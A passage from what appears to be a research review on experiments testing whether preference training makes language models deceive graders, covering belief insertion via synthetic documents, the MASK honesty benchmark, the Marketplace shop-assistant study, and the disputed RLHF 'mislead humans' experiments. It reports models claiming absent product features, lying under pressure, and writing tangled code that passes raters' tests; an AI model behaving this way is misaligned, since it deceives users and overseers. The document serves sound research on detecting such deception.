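Training on documents that state a false fact can also weaken a model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how much more probability models gave to "real" than to "fictional", and compared the results for 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones. The difference between the two groups was much smaller in models that had learned a single false fact from documents. If the lake documents had the same effect, the model might be more likely to make claims about lakes it had never read about, and an experimenter who skipped the pre-test might wrongly attribute this to preference training.

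Repeated details can also lead a model to associate facts that are meant to be separate. If one biologist surveys a hundred of the lakes, an error about one lake could spread to the rest. Apollo's researchers found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data. They responded by listing names and phrases to avoid and by adding random names to the instructions for writing documents. They also report that some trained models scored lower on general benchmarks and trailed off into gibberish, which happened in 2% to 10% of responses for one open model. Experimenters should screen for such damage before preference training begins.

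### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Putting the lake's record in the prompt avoids most of these problems. The experimenter can change the fish from one question to the next without retraining the model, and the model has access to the fact when it answers. But a false reply then contradicts a document in the prompt, which may be a different failure from contradicting something the model learned in training.

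| | Taught through documents | Supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What a neutral question measures | Recall of a learned fact | Reading of the supplied record |
| Main risks | Shallow recall, leakage, damage to other abilities | The model treats the record as an instruction or a made-up scenario |
| Cost of changing a fact | New documents and a new training run | Editing a line |
| Best suited to | Whether measured belief survives preference training | Whether the model reports what it has just read |

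Slocum and colleagues compared prompting with training on documents as ways to instill false facts, using the most convincing of 20 system prompts for each fact. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks, much as document-trained models did, but often abandoned them when challenged. Prompted models may be less likely to abandon facts about an invented lake, because those facts don't conflict with the model's existing knowledge as the false facts did.

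As a compromise, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts. They put each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, it rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The method worked less well for events after the model's training data ended, because the model had no prior knowledge of them and attributed them to the prompt. The model would also have no prior knowledge of invented lakes, so training it on documents about them seems safer for now.

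Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose on several tests, but they warn that the rate became harder to trust as a measure of belief because the training had optimised it directly. Preference training has the same problem if the grader rewards correct answers to the neutral question, because that question is then no longer an independent check.

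### The Marketplace experiment

*Machine Bullshit* put its facts in the prompt. Its Marketplace dataset simulates a shop in 1,200 scenarios, each with three products that have eight features. The assistant sees all or part of a feature table that the shopper cannot see. The experimenters made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in total, by changing the table's entry for the one feature the shopper wanted, such as 5G support, in the cheapest product. The entry showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent or had an undesirable value, or was left unspecified. The cheapest product creates the strongest incentive to claim the feature, because a shopper would be most pleased to find it at the lowest price.

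A separate language model classified each reply as claiming the feature was present, claiming it was absent, or leaving it uncertain. The table shows the full percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed present | Left uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Unknown | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
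| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Because the three versions are matched, the products and the wording of the requests are unlikely to explain the rise in false positive claims. *Machine Bullshit* concludes that RLHF amplifies deception substantially more when the truth is unknown. The difference is statistically clear but fairly modest, with the odds of a false positive claim rising about 21-fold when the feature was unknown and 16-fold when it was absent.

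The table also shows that RLHF made claims that a feature was present less reliable, but not claims that a feature was absent. With equal numbers of the three versions, 73% of the claims of presence were correct before training and only 39% afterwards. For claims of absence, the share was 75% before and 79% after, although the trained assistant said much less often that a feature was absent. It behaves more like a model that needs much less evidence to say that a feature is present than like one that has stopped tracking the truth.

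The comparison has no arm trained only on demonstrations. The trained models came from earlier work on hindsight feedback, in which raters judge advice after seeing its consequences.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The Bullshit Index (BI) is meant to measure that indifference. For each statement, let p be the probability that the model gives to its being true, and let y be 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Then

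BI = 1 − |r|, with r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] · √(s(1 − s)).

Here μ₁ is the average of p among statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average among those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and s is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between belief and claim is r. An index near 0 means claims follow belief closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, so the sign of r must be reported with the index.

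After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). *Machine Bullshit* interprets this as growing indifference to truth, but a lower threshold for claiming that a statement is true would also raise the index. Suppose the model's belief p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model claims a statement is true whenever p exceeds 0.5, the index is 0.13. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the index by 0.35 to 0.48, which is more than the measured increase, even though belief still determines every claim.

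Plotting the rate of positive claims against p separates the two explanations better. Indifference should produce a flat line, while a lower threshold for making claims should produce a curve that starts rising at lower values of p. *Machine Bullshit* includes a similar plot, in which claims increased most where belief was weak. That result rules out a uniform increase, but not a lower threshold.

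The claim that belief survived depends on how the experimenters measured p. They used the probability of the first token of the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

These answers may have changed less than the model's claims for reasons other than surviving belief. In the versions where the feature was present or absent, the prompt contained the correct answer, so the question mainly tested whether the model could still read a table. Multiple-choice questions also differ from the sales conversations used in training, so a change confined to those conversations might not affect the answers. First-token probabilities can also depend on the order and labels of the options. In the version where the feature was unknown, the model had no fact to believe, so a confident claim was a bluff and did not contradict a stored truth.

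Shuffling the options and asking for a free-form answer in a new conversation would address some of these objections. The experimenter could also ask a question that depends on the feature, such as which SIM card to buy for the phone, or fit a probe to the model's activations. A particularly useful addition would be a model whose belief really has changed, for instance because it learned a different fish for each lake from documents. If the multiple-choice test does not detect that change, stable answers after RLHF are weak evidence about belief. Without such a check, the Marketplace result is good evidence that the model could still give the right answer in another format, but only suggestive evidence that its beliefs were intact.

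### Neutral questions and the MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, developed a more careful way to measure belief with questions. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, a neutral question about it, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, the prompt might ask the model to write publicity for an organisation that would prefer a different figure.

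In the belief test, the model answers the direct question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two questions about related facts as a consistency check. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. A judge model extracts the proposition from each answer, and a program compares the model's answer under pressure with its neutral answer. Any contradiction counts as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer was correct, and accuracy is a separate score. Human labels agreed with the final automatic result in 86.4% of 150 validation examples.

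In early 2025, the ten models in the main published comparison lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but were, if anything, less honest. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and then asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time, which supports the test, although a self-report is also an output that preference training could change.

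Later models did much better. Scale AI, the data company that helped to build the benchmark, runs a public leaderboard, *MASK*, that uses the 500 private examples. As of 19 September 2025, honesty scores ranged from about 43% for Mistral Medium 3 to 96% for the leading model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% in its reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it, so a before-and-after study must keep that setting fixed.

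Developers also report their own results, which are harder to compare. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, notes that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that honesty training reduced how often the model lies. SpaceXAI's more recent *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and scores on a modified test may not be comparable with those on the original leaderboard.

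The original test's honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and cases with no stable belief both raise it. Scale AI puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 cases, is honest in 40 and has no stable belief in 20. After training, it lies in 30, is honest in 30 and has no stable belief in 40. Its honesty score has risen from 60% to 70%, but both before and after training it lies in half of the cases where it states a position and has a measurable belief. Reporting the results for every category would show this.

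Some of the pressure prompts also ask directly for a false statement, including about half of those that test disinformation. A model that complies may be showing obedience more than a general willingness to deceive, so an experiment on preference training should report results for these prompts separately from those that only tempt the model to lie.

Applying the MASK procedure to the lakes requires measuring the model's beliefs both before and after training. If the experimenter compares the trained model's claim only with its earlier belief, a model that has come to believe its false claim counts as a liar. If the experimenter uses only the later belief, the same model counts as honest, and the damage to its knowledge goes unnoticed. The model knew all 31 fish before training and still named 27 of them afterwards when asked a neutral question. Explaining the other four requires a comparison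 with the demonstration-only arm. If the model in that arm forgot a similar share of its fish, ordinary forgetting would explain the four, and preference training would have changed what the model told the angler far more than what it could recall.

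## Varying what graders can check

The lake experiment uses a single model, which has to learn from the register letter which lakes the grader can look up. Another way to test the effect of checking is to train several copies of one model and give the grader different access for each copy. If the copies are otherwise alike, any difference in their false-claim rates must come from what the graders could see and do.

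### Training copies that differ only in the grader's access

This proposed design uses invented numbers. The experimenter takes the SFT checkpoint that has already learned facts about the lakes and has it write two answers to each of 10,000 messages from anglers. Every group of graders judges all 10,000 pairs. One group also sees each lake's survey record, which names its main fish, while another sees only the message and the two answers. The experimenter then trains one copy of the checkpoint on each group's choices, using DPO with the same β and number of updates.

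Every copy trains on the same text, so apart from chance variation between runs, the copies can differ only because of the pairs on which the groups disagreed. If the groups disagree about 1,800 pairs, the experimenter can read a sample of them to see what the uninformed graders rewarded instead of accuracy.

PPO makes the copies harder to compare because each writes its own answers, so their training texts diverge. But a null result with DPO would not rule out an effect under PPO, because only PPO lets the model find new errors that its graders miss. It seems sensible to begin with DPO and then use PPO to repeat the arms with the most and least informed graders.

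Drift and persona selection both predict a higher overall false-claim rate under weaker checking, so every arm also needs a shared set of questions that all graders can check. For example, an angler might state the price of a day permit and say he hopes a week will cost less than £100. Any grader can work out whether it will. If the model can tell these questions from the others, drift predicts that it will answer them accurately in every arm. Persona selection predicts more false answers to them in the arms where graders could not check claims about the fish.

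### Ways to change a grader's access

| What the experimenter varies | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Graders see the whole survey record, part of it or none | Graders with the record may come to favour answers that quote it |
| Time | 30 seconds, 3 minutes or 10 minutes per pair | Hurried graders may rely more on length and tone |
| Tools | With or without a search of the survey archive | A tool catches some kinds of error and misses others |
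| Expertise | Fishery biologists or members of the public | Experts may prefer a different style |
| A "cannot judge" option | Graders may decline to choose | Fewer pairs remain for training |
| Timing of feedback | The angler rates the advice before or after the trip | The trip reveals only what the angler tried |

Source text is probably the easiest of these to vary on its own, because the same people can grade some pairs with it and others without it, in random order. Expertise is the hardest, since biologists and the public differ in more than their knowledge of fish. Researchers could estimate how much the two groups' tastes differ by showing both groups pairs in which both answers are true.

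The "cannot judge" option matters because people usually give an answer even when they have no basis for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review sixty years of survey research on this habit, including evidence that answers change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know". In preference data, they found that one annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Most of their evidence concerns judgments about values, and they accept that people's choices are steadier when one answer is clearly better. But a grader who has to choose between char and perch without a survey record has no more basis for a choice than that annotator had.

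The claim-or-hedge calculation shows how much the option to decline could change the incentive. With d = 0.2, q = 0.3 and c = 1, a claim has an average reward of 0.72, against 0.4 for a hedge. If graders decline whenever they could not check, and the experimenter drops those pairs, every remaining comparison is fully checked. A claim then averages −0.4, so hedging has the higher reward, although the model gets this signal from only a fifth of the pairs.

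That result depends on graders knowing when they have failed to check. If they recognise only half of these cases, a claim averages 0.53 and still beats the hedge. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, people were more often completely confident that a wrong answer to a reading question was correct. Graders with such confidence would not use the option. Dropping pairs also shortens training, so the experimenter should collect extra pairs until all arms have the same number.

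### Measuring checkability by planting errors

The experimenter can measure d by planting errors in known places. A label such as "expert graders" or "three minutes" is not enough to determine d, because experts may miss an error that a layperson with a search engine would catch, and a grader with the survey record may not read it.

In a proposed procedure, the experimenter copies 200 correct answers, changing only the name of the fish in each copy. The two versions match in length, tone and confidence. The experimenter scatters these 200 pairs among the 10,000 ordinary ones, with the same interface and time limit, and keeps the planted pairs out of the training data. A much higher proportion of planted errors might lead graders to search harder than they normally would.

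Graders who miss the error in a pair will still pick the true version half of the time, so if they notice the error in a share d of the pairs, their share of correct picks is d + (1 − d)/2. If graders pick the true version in 70% of the pairs, d is 0.4. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on d is about 13 percentage points, and halving it takes 800 pairs. When graders approve or reject single answers, the experimenter also needs to plant correct answers and count how many the graders reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but gives no information about which answers are true.

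If a reward model supplies the training signal, it should be tested on the same pairs before training starts. The test takes minutes and can reveal a broken experiment. A reward model that prefers the true version in only half of the pairs cannot reward accuracy on those questions.

The experimenter should repeat the measurement during training with two sets of errors: the fixed set of edited answers, and false answers that the current model wrote, paired with corrected versions. If d stays at 0.6 on the fixed set but falls from 0.6 to 0.35 on the model's own errors, the graders are as careful as before and the errors have become harder to catch. If d falls on both sets, the graders have probably become tired or careless. Showing some pairs to the same grader again, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for preference data in general, would show how much of the variation comes from guessing.

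### Why two levels are too few

With only an informed and an uninformed arm, the experimenter learns that access matters but not how. The reward calculation predicts a curve. Under the same assumptions as before, five hypothetical arms should end with these false-claim rates:

| Checkability (d) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted false-claim rate | 50% | 37% | 18% | 9% | 5% |

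The calculation gives 18% at d = 0.5, while a straight line between the two outer arms would pass through 29%. With only those two arms, an experimenter could not tell the curve from the line. A difference between the two extremes would be much weaker evidence for drift than a curve that bends where the rewards imply and whose bend moves when the experimenter changes the reward for hedging.

Intermediate levels also help separate the effect of checkability from the side effects in the table of levers. For example, a three-minute limit and the removal of the search tool might each lower d to 0.5. If only checkability matters, the two arms should end with similar false-claim rates. If the hurried graders produce a much less truthful model, something else about haste, such as a preference for short, confident answers, is contributing. Each level needs several training runs, and five levels with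 three runs each already require 15 trained models, so it is realistic to start with small models and narrow tasks.

### The theory of graders who see only part of the picture

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes this problem mathematically, starting with a grader who judges well but does not see everything that happened. The grader forms a belief about the unseen part and scores the result by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then rewards the model for making good outcomes look likely to the grader, even if it does not produce them.

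For answers that are simply right or wrong, and graders who either approve or reject, the argument reduces to an identity:

approval rate − correctness rate = wrong answers approved − right answers rejected,

where both terms on the right are shares of all answers. Training that raises approval without raising correctness must therefore increase the approval of wrong answers, reduce the rejection of right ones, or do both. The general result has the same form. Compared with a model that does what the grader truly wants, a model optimised for what the grader sees must make the grader overestimate it more or underestimate it less, except where the two models coincide.

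*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the harmful form of overestimation "deceptive inflation", a term that does not require intent to deceive. The other failure is "overjustification", in which the model gives up some real value to make its good work visible. For example, an assistant for anglers might fill its reply with permit prices, which the grader can confirm, and leave little room for the advice the angler wanted. An experiment that counts only false claims would not detect overjustification.

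The theory identifies the direction of the pressure, but it assumes a fully optimised model and does not estimate how far ordinary training will move a model in that direction. It also does not establish whether the resulting falsehoods will be limited to questions that graders cannot check.

### Reading questions and programs: the main experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known answers. QuALITY asks questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

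For QuALITY, they trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against two reward models: a task-specific one that imitated people's earlier judgments of answers and arguments, and a general one that used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For APPS, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

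People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The 35 raters for QuALITY had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The last column below shows false approval, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

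| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' error rate | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Checkability for these raters, as defined here, fell from 0.59 to 0.35 and from 0.53 to 0.30 on QuALITY, and from 0.70 to 0.52 on APPS. The raters put about as much effort into both versions. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for each, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

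If correctness is treated as constant, the identity from the theory can roughly divide the extra errors into wrong answers approved and right answers rejected. On APPS, almost all of the 14-point rise came from raters approving wrong programs. On QuALITY with the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and rejections of right answers by about 5. Raters there made more errors of both kinds, which a simple gain in persuasiveness would not produce.

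One programming example shows how the failure worked. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the official tests on a problem, and a rater quickly found its mistake because the code was clearly divided into parts. The program it wrote after training passed only 26.8%, but the code was tangled and hard to read, and it passed every test the rater thought to write.

The experiment is an incomplete test of grader access. The limits of three and ten minutes applied to the people who judged the finished models, and Wen and colleagues did not vary them. They leave the use of more and less capable raters to future work.

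Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect grader, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and false approval rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This is the closest the study comes to a second level of access. But on QuALITY, the perfect grader rewarded only the choice of answer and ignored the argument for it, so the explanations remained unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. Because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as disapproval, part of the smaller rise in false approval may reflect weak explanations rather than a more truthful model.

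### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind these results and found that on QuALITY both reward models scored the question, the choices and the argument without receiving the story. The language model received only the story's first 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle each question, it classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable.

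In most cases, then, the model could not have learned to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so. Consistent with this, the checkpoint from before PPO answered "B" 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models settled on one letter for about 98% of answers.

They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B because it can process much longer texts, and wrote new prompts that called for reasoning before the answer. The reward still rose during training, but accuracy, which had fallen in the original setup, now rose too, to above 70%.

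In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that could not see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had prevented learning. Unlike in the original experiment, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

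Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were intentional. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long document either, and that earlier research on weak supervision had also withheld the passage from judges. They said they had not prompted or trained the model to deceive, or written a reward for deception. They added that shortening the input is common in popular training software, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies still have to do it. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

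The reply reasonably defends the uninformed grader, since an experiment on checkability needs graders who cannot check, and withholding the story from the reward model is one way to create them. It is a weaker defence of shortening the language model's input. A grader can lack the time to read a story that the writer has read, and a model that cannot know the answer can do little but guess and argue for its guess. The published paper's summary of its training data lists no passage among the task-specific reward model's inputs, but, as Chandna and colleagues point out, the paper does not explain these limits to the reader.

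The repair changed the base model and the prompts as well as restoring the missing text. It covered only one of the three settings, and no people judged the results. It therefore shows that the fall in accuracy was sensitive to the setup, but not how often people would have approved the repaired model's remaining errors.

The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this experiment but would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues' report that a probe could barely detect the trained model's errors comes from the same set of experiments and needs the same caution.

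### Keeping the model's information fixed

The dispute suggests that experiments of this kind should vary what the grader knows while holding constant what the model knows. The grader and the model can each either know or not know the truth, which gives four combinations.

| | Grader can check | Grader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the information | Accurate answers win, and the model can supply them. The repaired run by Chandna and colleagues is here. | The model could report the truth, but a convincing falsehood may pay as well or better. This is the test of drift. |
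| Model lacks the information | Bluffs lose. The model should learn to hedge, if the task allows it. | The model can only guess and persuade. Most of the QuALITY training by Wen and colleagues is here. |

The repair changed both the model's access to the story and the grader's, so we cannot attribute the difference between the two experiments to the grader's access alone. The missing run would give Llama 3.1 the whole story and have a reward model without the story grade its answers. If the drift account is right, the reward should rise while accuracy stays flat or falls. If accuracy instead rose almost as much as in the repaired run, a model's own access to the truth would seem to keep it accurate even when the grader cannot check its answers. One reason might be that true answers are easier to defend, so even an uninformed grader tends to prefer them.

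Before any such run, the experimenter should confirm which cell of the table each question belongs to. They can plant errors to test whether the grader can check answers, and ask the model a neutral question, with exactly the input it will have during training, to test whether it can answer. Most of the questions about the shortened stories would have failed this second test if someone had applied it.

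The row in which the model lacks the information is still worth studying, because developers also want models to admit ignorance, but that is a separate question. Results for the untaught lakes belong in that row and should not be pooled with results for lakes the model knows.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which produced the shop assistants in the Marketplace experiment, comes closer to the rule. It keeps the assistant's information the same and varies when the customer gives feedback and how much the customer has learned by then.

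For most of the work, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It spoke to the assistants of two shops, decided whether to buy, and judged which shop had served it better. With immediate feedback, it made this judgment right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. With "oracle hindsight", it had all the outcome information. The simulated outcomes did not depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant could not increase its reward by describing them more favorably.

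Liang and colleagues compared customers' satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a utility score for how well the purchase had served them. The score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1. The results below are for Llama-2-7B.

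| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable, and nearly all of them were very satisfied with the service. The loss was greater with PPO than with DPO, as one would expect, because PPO can try new answers. Partial hindsight made the average utility positive under both methods. The average was still positive when Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, simulated the outcomes itself, with a utility of 0.12 under PPO.

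Two hundred people then tried versions of Llama-3-8B that Liang and colleagues had trained with DPO. Before learning what they had bought, people rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Afterwards the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second. The near-equal first ratings in effect measure checkability, since people could barely tell which assistant was misleading them when ordinary feedback would have been collected.

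These people tested the finished models but did not train them, so the case for hindsight as a training method depends on simulated customers. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer's choice between two shops with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two agreed every time. With only ten scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate has a lower bound of about 69%.

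Utility is also only an indirect measure of truthfulness, as one of their failure cases shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but had no way of learning that the cheaper model had them too. Drift predicts false statements like this one when hindsight makes only some claims checkable, although a single example cannot show how common they are.

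Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shop conversations, but the effects also extended to general benchmarks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, question-answering accuracy was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight. Average scores on TrustLLM's hallucination tests were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in the same order. Partial hindsight also led to higher accuracy on TruthfulQA than immediate feedback did.

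Persona selection could explain this spillover, and so could drift if the model has no cue that separates shop questions from others. The HaluEval results are also ambiguous, because a model can become worse at recognising somebody else's fabrications without becoming less honest.

Experimenters could also use hindsight to create the intermediate levels that a two-arm experiment lacks, by choosing how far ahead the grader sees. Liang and colleagues prove that after N steps of hindsight, the comparison between two assistants can be wrong by at most γ^(N+1)·R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible reward per step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With invented values of γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 10. The bound covers only consequences that have not yet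 arrived, not facts that no consequence would reveal, such as the price of the other dishwasher.

Their shop scenarios already allow a version of the price test proposed earlier for the Marketplace assistant, because the customer can see the prices in some scenarios and only the assistant can see them in others. A reanalysis could count false statements about price in each version, separately for the assistants trained on immediate feedback and those trained with hindsight.

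## Rewards that pay for an answer no checker can confirm

Human graders differ in patience, taste and knowledge, so an experimenter who relies on them seldom knows exactly how much reward a false answer earned in training. Bottman and Oblomkov instead had a program give the rewards, in amounts they chose. No person or reward model compares answers in their experiments, so the experiments are only an analogy for preference training. According to the drift account, models bluff where bluffing increases their reward. Because the reward amounts are known, one can calculate before training where that should begin.

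### Two tasks with an unchecked verdict

In the code task, the model reads a specification and a short Python function and decides whether the function is correct. Half the functions are reference solutions to published programming problems. The others are copies with one small change that makes them fail a hidden test. For example, one altered copy is supposed to compute terms of an arithmetic progression but has n − 2 where the reference has n − 1.

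If the model answers BUGGY, it has to supply a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong. A program runs both versions on that input, and the model receives r if the results differ. If the model answers CORRECT, it receives b without any check. The hidden tests could have checked this answer, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left them out of the reward so that every buggy function would represent one whose fault the available tests miss. On these functions, the model always receives b for falsely answering CORRECT, which means a checkability of zero in the claim-or-hedge calculation. The true answer, BUGGY, earns nothing unless the counterexample works.

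Most of the runs use logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. Given a list of facts and rules, the model must decide whether a goal follows from them. It answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A checker can verify both the proof and the list exactly. Each underivable puzzle is a copy of a derivable one with one element of one rule replaced, so length does not reveal the answer. The reward is 1 for DERIVABLE with a valid proof, b = 0.6 for DERIVABLE without one, r for UNDERIVABLE with a valid list, and 0 for UNDERIVABLE with an invalid list. Rewarding an unproved claim is artificial here, but it gives DERIVABLE the role that CORRECT has in the code task while keeping the ground truth exact.

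The outcome measure is truthfulness, meaning the share of buggy functions, or of underivable puzzles, that get the true verdict. Even so, the word "bluff" seems fair, because a probe could still detect the truth on the main set of puzzles.

### Deriving the threshold from one group of answers

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, the program scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

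Take a group of n answers to one buggy function, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts, meaning BUGGY with a counterexample. If a counterexample works with probability p, an attempt earns pr on average and the group's expected average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting this gives the expected advantage of each kind of answer:

bluff: [(n − k)/n]·(b − pr)

attempt: (k/n)·(pr − b)

The number of bluffs in the group affects the size of these terms but not their sign. In every mixed group, attempts gain if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs gain if it is below 1.

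Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes. Bottman and Oblomkov dropped this step. They calculate that including it would lower their main model's threshold to pr/b = 0.77, because rewards vary little in a group whose attempts all succeed, and dividing by a small standard deviation would make that group's advantages larger. They did not train a model with this step, so anyone who borrows the design should check whether their software includes it.

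The same comparison applies when a model may decline to answer. In a third task, on school mathematics problems, a correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. Adding λ to every score leaves the differences unchanged and makes the guaranteed reward b = λ and the reward for a correct answer r = 1 + λ. The threshold is then λ = p/(1 − p), which matches the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose. With p = 0.701, it is 2.34. At four times that penalty, both runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training. A guaranteed reward can therefore make a model understate what it knows as well as overstate it.

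### The pull from questions on which the unchecked verdict is right

The derivation so far covers only buggy functions. The functions in the other half of the training set have no bugs, so CORRECT is the right answer for them, and rewarding it there makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT for all functions, including buggy ones.

Let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on some function. The expected push that one group gives this verdict is

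(n − 1)·h(1 − h)·(average reward for BUGGY − average reward for CORRECT).

The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and shrinks to nothing when it always gives the same verdict. On a buggy function the difference in rewards is pr − b. On a correct one it is −b, because no counterexample can work. Summing over both classes, Bottman and Oblomkov find that the next training step makes true verdicts on buggy functions more likely when

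p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s·(W₀c)/(W₁b).

Here W₁ is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions, and W₀ is the same sum over the correct ones. The average difference in reward between the right and wrong verdicts on a correct function is c, and p̃ is the success rate p weighted towards functions on which the model is undecided. The coupling s is how strongly an update on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy functions. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, W₀/W₁ was 1.04, s was 0.89 and c equals b, so κ is about 0.92. True verdicts should therefore rise from the start only if the weighted ratio is above 1.92, or about 2.1 when calculated with the unweighted p.

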